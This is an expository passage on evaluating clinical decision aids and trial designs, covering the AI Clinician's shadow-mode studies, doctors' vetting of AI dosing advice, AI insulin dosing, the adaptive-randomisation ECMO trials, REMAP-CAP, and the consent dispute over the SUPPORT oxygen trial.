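These limits are typical of the field. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Dogani Rodrigues, Cavallari Strozze Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found seven randomised trials, all published between 2020 and 2025. None showed an increase in severe hypoglycaemia, but most were small and short.

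### The AI Clinician in shadow mode

The AI Clinician, the sepsis policy whose estimated benefit rested on a disputed reading of past records, began a similar move from records to the bedside. Its first bedside study, XP1, received ethical approval in January 2022. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the study was to run in two groups of British hospitals in shadow mode, where the software processes patients' data but the clinicians in charge do not see its advice. In a second stage, they would see it.

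Imperial College London's registry entry for XP1, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, describes a plan for doctors not treating the patient to write down the doses they would give, look at the AI Clinician's dose, and rate it from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The investigators would also record how often the necessary data were available and how often the software failed. They excluded patients who were not receiving full active care, which avoids some of the confusion between recovery and comfort care that affects the training records.

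According to the entry, the system could lower sepsis mortality by an estimated 10% in relative terms. This estimate is far more modest than the original score, which implied almost no deaths, but it still comes from past records.

Shadow mode is safe because it changes nobody's treatment, and XP1 did not require patients' consent. But because treatment doesn't change, shadow mode cannot show whether the advice works. If the software recommends a vasopressor and the doctor gives fluid, the investigators learn only what happened after the fluid. They can still find out whether the software works with live data and whether its doses alarm experienced doctors.

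Imperial also planned to retrain the model on British records, according to a project description at HDR UK, a national health data institute. The plan included checking whether past patients who had received the recommended doses did better, a comparison that had already proved unreliable in the American data.

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next planned study, which would put the AI Clinician on bedside computers in four intensive care units. It would have 64 participants, counting both patients and doctors. At each use, a doctor would judge the suggested dose, say whether it would change the prescription, and say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it automatically. The study was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial.

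The investigators planned to finish XP2 by June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and the study's status is now "unknown". Other copies of the registry list XP2 as not yet enrolling. The XP2 entry describes XP1 as a completed test of safety in shadow mode, although XP1's own entry still lists it as recruiting. None of these entries gives results. More than eight years after the original paper, no bedside trial has produced public evidence that the AI Clinician improves patients' outcomes.

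### Would a doctor stop a dangerous dose?

Both the insulin systems and the AI Clinician leave the final decision to a doctor. That protects patients only if doctors recognise bad advice, and few studies have tested whether they do.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test, run by the AI Clinician's developers. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each examined six simulated sepsis patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. They chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were dangerous, with extreme over- or underdosing.

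Doctors stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations. The study's summary gives 92%, but that includes cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the dose. For about six of the 76 dangerous recommendations, doctors did neither. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

A system that advises repeatedly gives doctors many chances to miss a dangerous recommendation. Suppose it makes 18 recommendations per patient, the most that fit in one of the AI Clinician's training records, and 5% of them are dangerous. If doctors miss 17% of the dangerous ones, independently each time, about one patient in seven will get at least one dangerous dose. The doctors will also reject about five good recommendations per patient.

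Doctors on real wards might catch unsafe advice more or less often than those in the simulation did. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, and saw dangerous advice a third of the time, all of which should have kept them alert. The errors were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may exaggerate how often doctors would intervene. A policy that imitates doctors can give the sickest patients slightly too little vasopressor, and that error would be much harder to catch. On the other hand, a real ward has other staff who might notice a mistake.

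Colleagues can also make things worse. In one dangerous scenario per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the dose then let it go ahead.

Explanations did not seem to help either. The researchers displayed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation, such as the patient measurements that had influenced it most. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was dangerous, but they did not look more often at the explanations, or back at the chart or the monitor to work out what was wrong.

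Doctors can reject only advice that looks wrong to them, but a policy that is better than current practice must sometimes recommend something they would not have chosen. Vetoing everything unusual blocks the policy's improvements along with its mistakes, while doctors who accept unusual advice because the system is supposed to know better are no longer checking it. Festor's team call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Resolving it requires evidence, independent of the doctor's own judgement, about which unusual doses help.

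### Better than the advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used advice from a real system and looked at cases where the right answer was less obvious. Their model learned from 21,065 patients in a newer version of the Boston database. For each new patient, it finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by which of 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment they received, and recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. With 100 cases split among 12 combinations, the rarer ones may have very few cases, so here too a treatment can look good by chance.

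On 6,928 other patients, weighted importance sampling gave the model's policy a value 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared in complex cases. The model scored 1.43 points below the doctors where the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 points below for patients with abnormal results in at least five body systems. Both intervals include zero, so the model may not be worse than doctors in these groups, but its drop in performance compared with simpler cases was statistically significant. Severity alone did not explain the drop, since the model kept most of its advantage among patients with high organ-failure scores.

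These estimates have the usual weaknesses of importance sampling, but they still suggest that an average over all patients can hide poor advice for those whose doctors most need help.

Between October and December 2025, the researchers gave 228 American critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Each physician decided on four to six cases, choosing from 14 to 16 possible treatments. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a decision counted as optimal if no other treatment had a higher rating. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and withheld the advice for one case.

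| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Of the physicians who saw a single recommendation, 56.3% chose well, compared with 31.8% if they had all followed it. This is good evidence that they were not following the system blindly. It doesn't show that the advice helped, because 47.1% chose well without any advice, and the difference from 56.3% was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.077). The other two forms of advice made little difference.

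Sivaraman and colleagues argue that physicians improved poor advice by adapting it. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians who saw it chose a treatment one step away, such as the same fluid with a different vasopressor plan, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than ones further away. A few participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. An earlier study of 24 clinicians by the same group, summarised in HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs*, found that some clinicians negotiated with a system's advice, while others ignored it or relied on it.

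Some physicians did not adapt the advice, even when it was poor. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Bad warnings also did harm by steering physicians away from good treatments. The share choosing one of the treatments the system warned against fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

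The experiment measures agreement with five experts, who may be wrong. If a learned policy suggested a better treatment that no expert would recommend, it would count as a mistake. The results still show that the quality of a system's advice poorly predicts the decisions doctors make with it. A hospital would have to test the doctors and the system together, with the display it planned to use.

### Why insulin got further

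The greatest advantage of insulin dosing over sepsis treatment is quick feedback. A patient in the RL-DITR trial had seven finger-prick readings a day, so five days produced up to 35 measurements of how well the doses were working. In sepsis, survival gives only one result per patient. Ying and colleagues needed only 142 patients to compare their system with doctors, while the trial of the vasopressin rule outlined in the previous section would need about 7,600.

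Doctors also know much more about what insulin does than about the effects of sepsis treatments, where experts disagree even about whether a patient needs more fluid or less. A larger dose of insulin lowers glucose, and simple formulas already give reasonable adjustments. One formula, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison, adds 2 units of long-acting insulin if the morning reading is between 6.1 and 7.7 mmol/L, 4 units if it is between 7.8 and 9.9, and 6 units if it is higher. Because doctors base the dose mainly on readings that are in the record, hidden reasons for their choices are less likely to distort what an algorithm learns.

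This knowledge lets engineers build good simulators. With virtual patients like those in Frost and colleagues' simulated trial, they can test automatic pumps for thousands of simulated days before anyone wears one. Some of these pumps now work without human decisions. In one of the seven trials that Dogani Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed, six adults with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin, spent a week using a pump controlled by a small neural network. Without any information about meals, the pump kept their glucose in range 67.7% of the time. RL-DITR's patient model is weaker because it learned from records instead of physiology, but hospital staff could check its predictions against a real reading within hours. In the sepsis simulators, the effects of most treatments are guesses that no quick measurement can confirm.

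Mistakes with insulin are also easier to notice and correct than mistakes in sepsis treatment. A finger-prick test detects low glucose in seconds, and sugar usually reverses it within minutes. A sepsis patient who gets too much fluid or too little vasopressor may suffer lasting organ damage before anyone notices. Many sepsis patients die even with good care, so staff may never find out that the dose was wrong.

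Insulin dosing is ahead of sepsis advice partly because its test was easier. Time in range is a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as avoiding blindness or kidney failure. The AI Clinician's developers had refused to use blood pressure in this way. Diabetes researchers have better reason to trust their surrogate, since controlling glucose over the long term is known to reduce complications, but five days of good control in hospital are only a small part of long-term control.

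The insulin trials also enrolled patients for whom dosing is relatively predictable. Ying and colleagues studied people admitted to specialist wards mainly to get their glucose under control, and excluded those with severe infections or planned surgery. The trial did not cover patients with stress, steroid treatment or tube feeding, which can each make glucose swing unpredictably and often occur together in patients with diabetes and sepsis.

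## Newborns and the heart-lung machine: when a trial should stop using the losing treatment

In the insulin trial, the worse treatment might have meant an extra hour a day outside the target range, but in trials of newborns with failing lungs it could mean death. In the early 1980s, hospitals treated these babies with ventilators, oxygen and drugs. A few centres also offered extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a simplified heart-lung machine. It drains blood from a large vein, passes it over a membrane that adds oxygen, and pumps it back into the body. This lets the lungs rest for several days without the pressure of a ventilator, which can injure them. But the baby needs blood thinners, which can cause bleeding in the brain, and surgeons often have to close one of the main arteries to the head.

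Robert Bartlett's group at the University of Michigan had reported that 28 of 40 dying babies over 2 kg survived after treatment with a heart-lung machine (ECMO). The group expected most such babies to die on a ventilator. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) explains that the group felt obliged to run a randomised trial but did not want to withhold a lifesaving treatment from half the babies in it.

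### An urn with changing odds

The trial used response-adaptive randomisation, which shifts the odds of assignment towards the treatment that is doing better so far. The version used, called randomised play-the-winner, works like an urn that starts with one ball for ECMO and one for standard care. For each baby, the statisticians draw a ball, assign that treatment and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add a ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment. Once they have added ten balls for one treatment, they stop drawing and give every later baby that treatment.

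| Baby | ECMO balls : standard balls | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2 : 1 | 67% | Standard | Died |
| 3 | 3 : 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 to 9 | 4 : 1, rising to 9 : 1 | 80%, rising to 90% | ECMO | All survived |
| 10 | 10 : 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

Two more babies then received ECMO without a random draw. All 11 ECMO babies left hospital alive, though three died later. The one baby on standard care died. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that the study "proves that ECMO improves survival".

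Few specialists were persuaded, because one baby cannot show how often standard care fails. The design made such a result likely. As long as ECMO babies survive and the others die, every result adds an ECMO ball, so the chance of being assigned standard care is 1/2 for the first baby, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. On average, about two of the ten babies would receive standard care, and the chance that one or none would was 36%. Bartlett and colleagues later wished they had started with two or three pairs of balls, but even three pairs would have raised the expected number on standard care only to about three.

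The baby on standard care was also the oldest of the 12 at entry, and critics considered him the most severely ill. The case for ECMO therefore depended on what had happened to earlier patients. Bartlett's group said that before it had ECMO, over 90% of similar babies died, but it published no supporting data. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with a similar condition had survived on a modified form of ventilation.

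### Four deaths in Boston

Doctors at two Harvard hospitals in Boston thought the evidence for ECMO was too weak to justify routine use. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes the trial they ran from 1986 to 1988. It enrolled babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, in which the blood vessels of the lungs stay tight after birth and too little blood picks up oxygen. Of 13 such babies in the hospitals' records for 1982 and 1983, 11 had died. The investigators designed the trial assuming 20% survival with standard care and 80% with ECMO.

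Each baby had an equal chance of getting either treatment until four babies in one group had died, after which all new patients would get the other treatment. This happened after 19 babies, when four of the ten on standard care had died and none of the nine on ECMO had. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 survived.

If four of the 19 babies would have died under either treatment, there was a 5.4% chance that all four would be in the standard-care group, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Ware got a significant result by including the later 20 babies, but none of them had been randomly assigned to standard care. The groups may also have differed by chance. All four babies who died on standard care had come from other hospitals, while all five standard-care babies born at the trial hospitals survived.

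Mortality with standard care was 40%, less than half the 85% in the hospitals' records. Ware acknowledges that the team had searched those records for groups with high mortality, which makes the 85% more likely to be an overestimate. The trial also had so few babies that chance could explain the difference. Either way, the records were a poor basis for assuming that nearly every baby on standard care would die.

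### Parents who were not told

In both trials, doctors assigned the treatment first and asked for consent only if the baby was assigned to ECMO, a method the statistician Marvin Zelen had proposed in 1979. Parents of babies assigned to standard care in Boston did not learn that their child was in a trial, or that the choice not to use ECMO had been random. Bartlett and colleagues argued that doctors need consent only for the new treatment, and that asking before assignment would confuse distraught parents and leave them feeling guilty if their child died.

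Royall (1989), in *Comment*, called the Boston study "deeply disturbing" and saw no good reason to keep these parents uninformed after treatment was assigned. Ware (1989), in *Rejoinder*, replied that nobody had been denied ECMO, because the hospitals had decided to use it for this condition only within the trial. Ware also argued that telling the parents would have added to their distress without helping their child, but conceded that not telling them conflicted with the goal of being open with families.

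The reply is weak, because ECMO was available elsewhere. Five other babies qualified for the trial but couldn't join because of a shortage of staff or machines, and one of them received ECMO at another hospital and survived. Parents who knew about the trial could have asked for a transfer. The possibility that some might refuse to take part, making the trial harder to complete, is a poor reason not to tell them.

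### The British trial

British doctors were still reluctant to refer babies for ECMO, partly because they feared that survivors would be disabled. The country's five ECMO centres agreed to offer it to newborns only within a randomised trial. *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group, 1996) enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. It randomly assigned them to transfer to an ECMO centre or to continued standard care where they were.

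| Trial | Babies on standard care | Deaths | Babies assigned to ECMO | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, randomised babies | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Boston, randomised babies | 10 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 92 | 54 (59%) | 93 | 30 (32%) |

An independent committee monitored the trial's results, with no fixed number of deaths at which to stop. In November 1995 it advised ending recruitment because ECMO had a clear advantage. The risk ratio for death was 0.55 (0.39 to 0.77), although only 84% of the babies assigned to ECMO received it.

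Such committees usually require very strong evidence to stop a trial early, because every look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. If two treatments are equally good and investigators test for a difference at the 5% level five times during a trial, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. The British result had a *p*-value of 0.0005, which even repeated testing would very rarely produce if the treatments were equally good.

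The fear of disability was mostly unfounded. Elbourne, Field and Mugford (2002), in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants*, report that the risk of death or severe disability at four years was 38% lower in the ECMO group. Still, nearly half of all children in the trial had died or were severely disabled by then. The benefit was unclear for babies with a hole in the diaphragm. All 17 on standard care died before leaving hospital, and 16 of the 18 assigned to ECMO had died or were severely disabled by age four.

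### Whose uncertainty counts?

Arguments about such trials usually start from the premise that doctors owe each patient the best treatment they know of. Trials assign treatments at random, so a doctor may enrol a patient only if neither treatment is known to be worse. Charles Fried named this requirement "equipoise" in a 1974 book on medical experiments.

Freedman (1987) points out in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that almost no trial can meet the requirement of equipoise if it means the doctor's own uncertainty. People who design a trial of a new treatment usually have some reason to think it is better. Even if they begin with no preference, the first pair of results counts as much towards the final conclusion as the last, so a doctor who would hesitate to enrol the last pair of patients should already hesitate after the first.

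Freedman proposed replacing personal uncertainty with clinical equipoise, meaning honest disagreement among experts. He argued that good medicine is what the profession accepts on public evidence, so a doctor has no duty to act on a hunch that colleagues do not share. By this standard, Bartlett could believe in ECMO and still run a trial if competent colleagues disagreed and the trial had a reasonable chance of settling the disagreement. The trial should stop once the investigators believe that no open-minded expert who saw the results would still prefer the losing treatment.

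By this standard, the disagreement among experts justified testing ECMO, but the Michigan trial's design was not justified. It was likely to put only one or two babies on standard care, so its result was unlikely to change the experts' minds.

In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, Miller and Brody (2007) reject the premise that a doctor running a trial has the same duties as one treating a patient. They argue that equipoise combines two separate principles. The first, which everyone accepts, is that a trial should address a question whose answer is unknown. The second is that no participant should get a treatment known to be inferior. A trial comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo can satisfy the first but violate the second, because effective antidepressants already exist.

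Miller and Brody also point out that doctors giving ordinary care choose what seems best for the individual, without tossing a coin or hiding from themselves which drug they have prescribed. If the duties of ordinary care applied to research, no randomised trial would be allowed, even between two equally promising treatments. They would instead ask whether the risks are reasonable, whether the knowledge is worth them and whether participants have consented. In *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003), they had already called for abandoning clinical equipoise.

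Paul Miller and Charles Weijer defend equipoise in *Rehabilitating equipoise* (2003), arguing that Fried's and Freedman's versions can be separated and need not conflict. Evans and London, in *Equipoise and the Criteria for Reasonable Action*, defend it as a standard for starting and ending trials. Others object to abandoning equipoise because researchers could then ask sick patients to accept worse treatment for other people's benefit.

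That last objection is especially strong for newborns, who cannot volunteer to make a sacrifice. Asking whether a risk of death is "reasonable" also gives investigators little help in deciding when to stop. But Miller and Brody are right that assigning treatment by chance is not ordinary care, which is a good reason to tell parents about it, even if expert disagreement justifies running the trial.

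### Did the later trials wrong the babies in them?

Royall argued that the Boston investigators should not have assigned even one baby to standard care, and used Ware's calculation to support this. Ware had started with equal probabilities that ECMO was better than, equal to or worse than standard care. After the results from the 19 babies, the probability was 89% that ECMO was better and 1% that it was worse, and Ware concluded that further randomisation would be hard to defend. Royall put the ten randomised Michigan babies into the same formula and got 90% and 1%, so Ware's reason for stopping randomisation would also have been a reason not to begin the Boston trial.

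This shows that Ware's standard was inconsistent, but not that the Michigan evidence was strong. Even if we leave out the one baby on standard care, the nine ECMO survivors give a 73% probability that ECMO is better. The formula initially treats every survival rate with standard care from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so nine survivors in a row count in favor of ECMO even with nothing to compare them with. Ware replied that the treatment of hundreds or thousands of future babies should not depend on "such scanty evidence".

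Some statisticians thought the earlier evidence was sufficient. In a comment printed with Ware's article, Donald Berry argued that past patients' results and the Michigan trial together made it unethical to assign babies to standard care. The philosopher John Worrall takes a similar view of the historical evidence in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine* (2008). He finds it implausible that anything except ECMO could have raised survival from 20% to 80%, and argues that nobody can judge whether these trials were ethical without first deciding what counts as good evidence.

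The later trials suggest that the historical comparison was right about the direction of the effect but exaggerated its size. Mortality with standard care was 40% in Boston and 59% in Britain, not 80%, and a third of the British babies assigned to ECMO died. Some of the difference may be due to which babies entered each study. Berry thought the Michigan babies were generally sicker than those in Boston.

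The Boston investigators therefore had good reason to run another trial, but theirs was too small to be convincing. After ten of the later babies had received ECMO, the investigators asked two newborn specialists and two statisticians to review the study. All four advised them to start randomising again, but the investigators refused. Worrall quotes the statistician Stuart Pocock, who argued that stopping so early may have harmed babies elsewhere by prolonging the uncertainty.

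The British trial shows how much harm that uncertainty could do. If babies on standard care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer of them would have died. A larger trial in the 1980s might have prevented many of those deaths, though more babies in Boston would have died on standard care. But without the British trial, most of these babies would probably have received standard care anyway, since few British doctors were willing to refer them for ECMO. The trial gave half of them access to it and produced strong enough evidence for the country to set up a national service.

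### What shifting the odds costs

Response-adaptive randomisation can ease this conflict by giving more patients the better treatment while the trial continues, but it provides less information about the worse one. Suppose 100 patients join a trial in which 60% die on one treatment and 30% on the other. With equal groups, we expect 45 deaths, and the estimated difference has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. If 90 patients get the better treatment, we expect 33 deaths, but the standard error rises to 16 points. The trial would then need about 290 patients to be as precise as with equal groups, and patients elsewhere would wait longer for the answer. A 2:1 split loses much less precision, with 40 expected deaths and a standard error of 10 points.

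Changes over time can also bias the result. In this invented trial, the two treatments are equally good, but general care improves between the first 100 patients and the second 100. Treatment A has a lucky start, so the odds of assignment shift to 4:1 in its favour.

| Patients | A: patients | A: deaths | A: mortality | B: patients | B: deaths | B: mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 50 | 23 | 46% | 50 | 27 | 54% |
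| Second 100 | 80 | 24 | 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All 200 | 130 | 47 | 36% | 70 | 33 | 47% |

Treatment A appears to lower mortality by 11 percentage points. Time confounds this comparison, as severity did earlier, because most A patients joined after care had improved. Standardising with equal weight for each period gives mortality of 38% for A and 42% for the other treatment. The remaining four-point gap comes from the lucky start, which more patients would tend to even out. But the correction needs overlap, meaning patients on both treatments in every period, and nobody in the later part of the Boston trial was assigned to standard care.

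The Michigan trial also raises an ethical problem. Its tenth baby had a 1 in 11 chance of getting standard care, even though the investigators by then strongly believed it was worse. If the evidence is good enough to justify odds of 10:1, it is hard to explain to the eleventh family why their child should still risk the losing treatment. Ware considered the Boston design's all-at-once switch an advantage because it avoided a long period of very unequal odds.

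### REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP, an international trial that began in 2016, uses response-adaptive randomisation on a much larger scale. It enrols intensive-care patients with severe pneumonia and tests several kinds of treatment at once, so one patient can take part in several comparisons. At scheduled analyses, a statistical model estimates the probability that each treatment is best, adjusting for when each patient joined. The investigators can then give new patients a higher chance of receiving the treatments most likely to be best, an approach related to Thompson sampling. They can also end a comparison when the probability that a treatment is better passes 99%.

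During the COVID-19 pandemic, REMAP-CAP tested tocilizumab, an arthritis drug that reduces inflammation. *Interleukin-6 Receptor Antagonists in Critically Ill Patients with Covid-19* (REMAP-CAP Investigators, 2021) reported that 98 of 350 patients on the drug died in hospital (28%), compared with 142 of 397 who received no drug of this kind (36%). The probability that tocilizumab improved the main outcome, which combined survival with days free of organ support, was above 99.9%. Once tocilizumab passed the threshold, the trial stopped assigning patients to the group that received no such drug.

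Shifting the odds can't have helped the patients in this comparison much, since the two groups were of similar size. Patients who joined later benefited because the trial stopped using the losing option. The British RECOVERY trial, which kept its odds fixed, also found that tocilizumab saved lives. Among its 4,116 hospital patients, 31% died with the drug and 35% without it. The difference may be smaller because RECOVERY's patients were less severely ill, but trials that stop early also tend to overestimate benefits, because they often stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

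Statisticians still disagree about shifting the odds. Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued in 2011 that it offers little over a fixed 1:1 or 2:1 split when a trial compares two treatments. In *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2020), Michael Proschan and Scott Evans advised against it, largely because of changes over time. David Robertson and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of the criticisms apply only to particular versions, and that the method's value depends on the trial. It is easier to justify when a trial compares several treatments, because investigators can assign fewer patients to the weakest ones while keeping the control group large. The Michigan trial compared only two treatments, and its urn method had no rule to keep the control group from shrinking to a single baby.

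## Oxygen for premature babies: consent to a trial of ordinary care

The ECMO trials tested a new machine against ordinary treatment. SUPPORT, an American trial that began in 2005, compared two versions of ordinary treatment, but researchers still argued for years about what its investigators should have told parents. Very premature babies often need extra oxygen because their lungs are immature. Too little can damage the brain or kill, and too much can cause retinopathy of prematurity, an abnormal growth of blood vessels at the back of the eye that sometimes leads to blindness. Doctors therefore aim for a target range of oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. The accepted range was 85% to 95%, and nobody knew which part of it was best.

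Doctors had already made the mistake of giving premature babies too much oxygen, and then too little. According to a 2013 letter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), generous use of oxygen led to an epidemic of blindness in the 1940s. Trials in the 1950s showed that less oxygen prevented much of it, and hospitals cut back sharply. A 1973 analysis estimated that 16 babies may have died for each one whose sight this saved. Nurses in the first of those trials had feared that less oxygen would kill babies, and some of them turned it up at night for the low-oxygen group, then turned it down again before going off duty.

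By the early 2000s, records suggested that hospitals could safely lower their oxygen targets again. In a comparison of five intensive care units, 27% of babies needed treatment for severe eye disease when the target was 88–98% oxygen saturation, but only 6% did when it was 70–90%. Death rates did not differ significantly. Lower targets were becoming common, although no modern trial had tested them from birth.

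### Two halves of one range

Carlo, Finer and colleagues (2010) report the results of SUPPORT in *Target Ranges of Oxygen Saturation in Extremely Preterm Infants*. They randomly assigned 1,316 babies born after 24 to 27 weeks of pregnancy to a target oxygen saturation of 85–89% or 91–95%. Parents gave written consent before the birth. The trial also compared two methods of breathing support, but that comparison caused no controversy.

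Staff who knew a baby's group might have adjusted the oxygen to suit their own beliefs, as the nurses had in the 1950s. The investigators therefore altered the pulse oximeters, the monitors that measure saturation through a sensor on the hand or foot. Staff in both groups tried to keep the displayed number between 88% and 92%. A display of 90% meant a true saturation of 87% in the lower group and 93% in the higher group. The difference between displayed and true saturation shrank gradually towards the extremes, and the monitors showed true values below 84% and above 96%.

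Investigators in Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Canada ran four very similar trials, and before any results were in, all five teams agreed to combine their data. Askie, Darlow and colleagues (2018) analysed the combined data on 4,965 babies in *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability*.

| Trials | Outcome | Target 85–89% | Target 91–95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT | Death before leaving hospital | 130 of 654 (19.9%) | 107 of 662 (16.2%) |
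| SUPPORT | Severe eye disease among survivors | 41 of 475 (8.6%) | 91 of 509 (17.9%) |
| SUPPORT | Either of these | 171 of 605 (28.3%) | 198 of 616 (32.1%) |
| All five | Death by 18–24 months | 484 of 2,433 (19.9%) | 418 of 2,440 (17.1%) |
| All five | Treatment for eye disease | 220 of 2,020 (10.9%) | 308 of 2,065 (14.9%) |
| All five | Severe bowel disease | 227 of 2,464 (9.2%) | 170 of 2,465 (6.9%) |
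| All five | Death or major disability | 1,191 of 2,228 (53.5%) | 1,150 of 2,229 (51.6%) |

SUPPORT's main outcome was death or severe eye disease. The two groups did not differ significantly on it because the lower oxygen target prevented some cases of severe eye disease but led to more deaths, about one extra death for every two cases prevented. This outcome counts death and severe eye disease as equally bad, although few parents would consider them so.

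The evidence on deaths was borderline in SUPPORT alone (risk ratio 1.27, 1.01 to 1.60) and firmer in the combined data (1.17, 1.04 to 1.31). The British and Australian investigators had stopped their trials early after jointly analysing deaths. The eye results were less worrying than they first seemed. Severe visual impairment was about equally rare in both groups, probably because doctors can usually treat the eye disease in time.

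The older records had been correct about eye disease but had not shown the increase in deaths, which they were too small to detect reliably. A study needs about 3,000 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 17.1% to 19.9%, and a comparison of five units has far fewer.

International bodies now recommend an oxygen saturation target of 90–95%, according to *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*. In *Pulse oximeter saturation target limits for preterm infants*, Huizing, Villamor-Martínez and colleagues (2016) surveyed 193 European units and found 40 different target ranges. Four-fifths of the units had changed their limits in the previous ten years, and those that raised them expected fewer deaths.

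### What parents read

The government's inquiry began with a complaint emailed in May 2011. According to the department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the email alleged that some babies had received too little oxygen and that the researchers had not obtained informed consent. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that enforces the rules on research with people, investigated the University of Alabama at Birmingham, which had led the oxygen part of the trial.

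In March 2013 OHRP found that the university's consent form broke the rule requiring a description of "reasonably foreseeable risks". The form listed less severe eye disease as a possible benefit of the lower range, but the only risk it listed in connection with the oxygen targets was that the monitor's sensor might irritate the baby's skin. It did not mention that the target might affect the baby's chance of survival, even though death was part of the trial's main outcome. OHRP found similar problems in the forms that all the other ethics boards had approved. The template for those forms stated that, because every treatment was standard care, there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby".

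The finding caused an outcry. The editor of the journal that had published SUPPORT, the heads of the National Institutes of Health and many bioethicists defended the investigators. According to *Comparative effectiveness research*, they mainly argued that both targets were within the accepted range and that no evidence at the time showed that survival differed within it. Several SUPPORT investigators had earlier suggested that the trial could have gone ahead without consent. Other ethicists supported OHRP, as did the consumer group Public Citizen, which examined the consent forms from 22 institutions and concluded that OHRP had understated the forms' faults.

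OHRP (2013) answered in June. It accepted that the trial was ethically designed, that its investigators had not expected a difference in deaths, and that recent studies had not shown one. But it pointed out that worry about deaths at low saturations was a central reason for the trials. Some units refused to go below 90%, and the planners had wanted samples large enough to rule out small but important differences in mortality.

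OHRP also quoted the consent form from the New Zealand trial, which told parents in 2005 that too little oxygen for long periods may "increase the risk the baby will not survive". This is the best evidence against the investigators' defence, because researchers with the same knowledge, running almost the same trial, had described the risk in a sentence. The experts' equipoise was a good reason to run SUPPORT, but the investigators could also have told parents about it.

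Many parents evidently wanted to choose. Parents refused consent for 748 babies and gave it for 1,384, so about a third of those who answered said no.

### Does randomising within accepted care add risk?

The defenders' argument is strongest in a hospital where treatment depends on the doctor's habit. Suppose one doctor always aims for the lower half of the range and another for the upper half, and which doctor a baby gets depends on the staff roster. At the death rates in SUPPORT, about 20% of the first doctor's patients die and 16% of the second's, or 18% overall if they treat equal numbers. If the hospital then runs a trial that assigns half the babies to each target, 18% still die, so the trial adds no risk on average.

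But it does change the risk for a particular baby. A baby under the second doctor has a 16% risk of death outside the trial and 18% inside it, while the risk of severe eye disease among survivors falls from 18% to 13%. For a baby under the first doctor, the trial lowers the risk of death and raises the risk of eye disease. Half of the babies get a different target from the one their doctor would have chosen.

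Nobody knew these numbers in advance, so the investigators could not have told parents whether joining would help or harm their baby, but they could have explained that the choice of oxygen level might affect the risks of death and blindness. Parents who feared death much more than blindness would have had a reason to refuse if their doctor aimed for high oxygen levels, even if the evidence was weak.

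The case for detailed consent is weaker if parents can't choose the doctor, because the roster then already assigns one by chance. Even so, parents asked for consent would learn that the two doctors differ, and some might ask for the other one.

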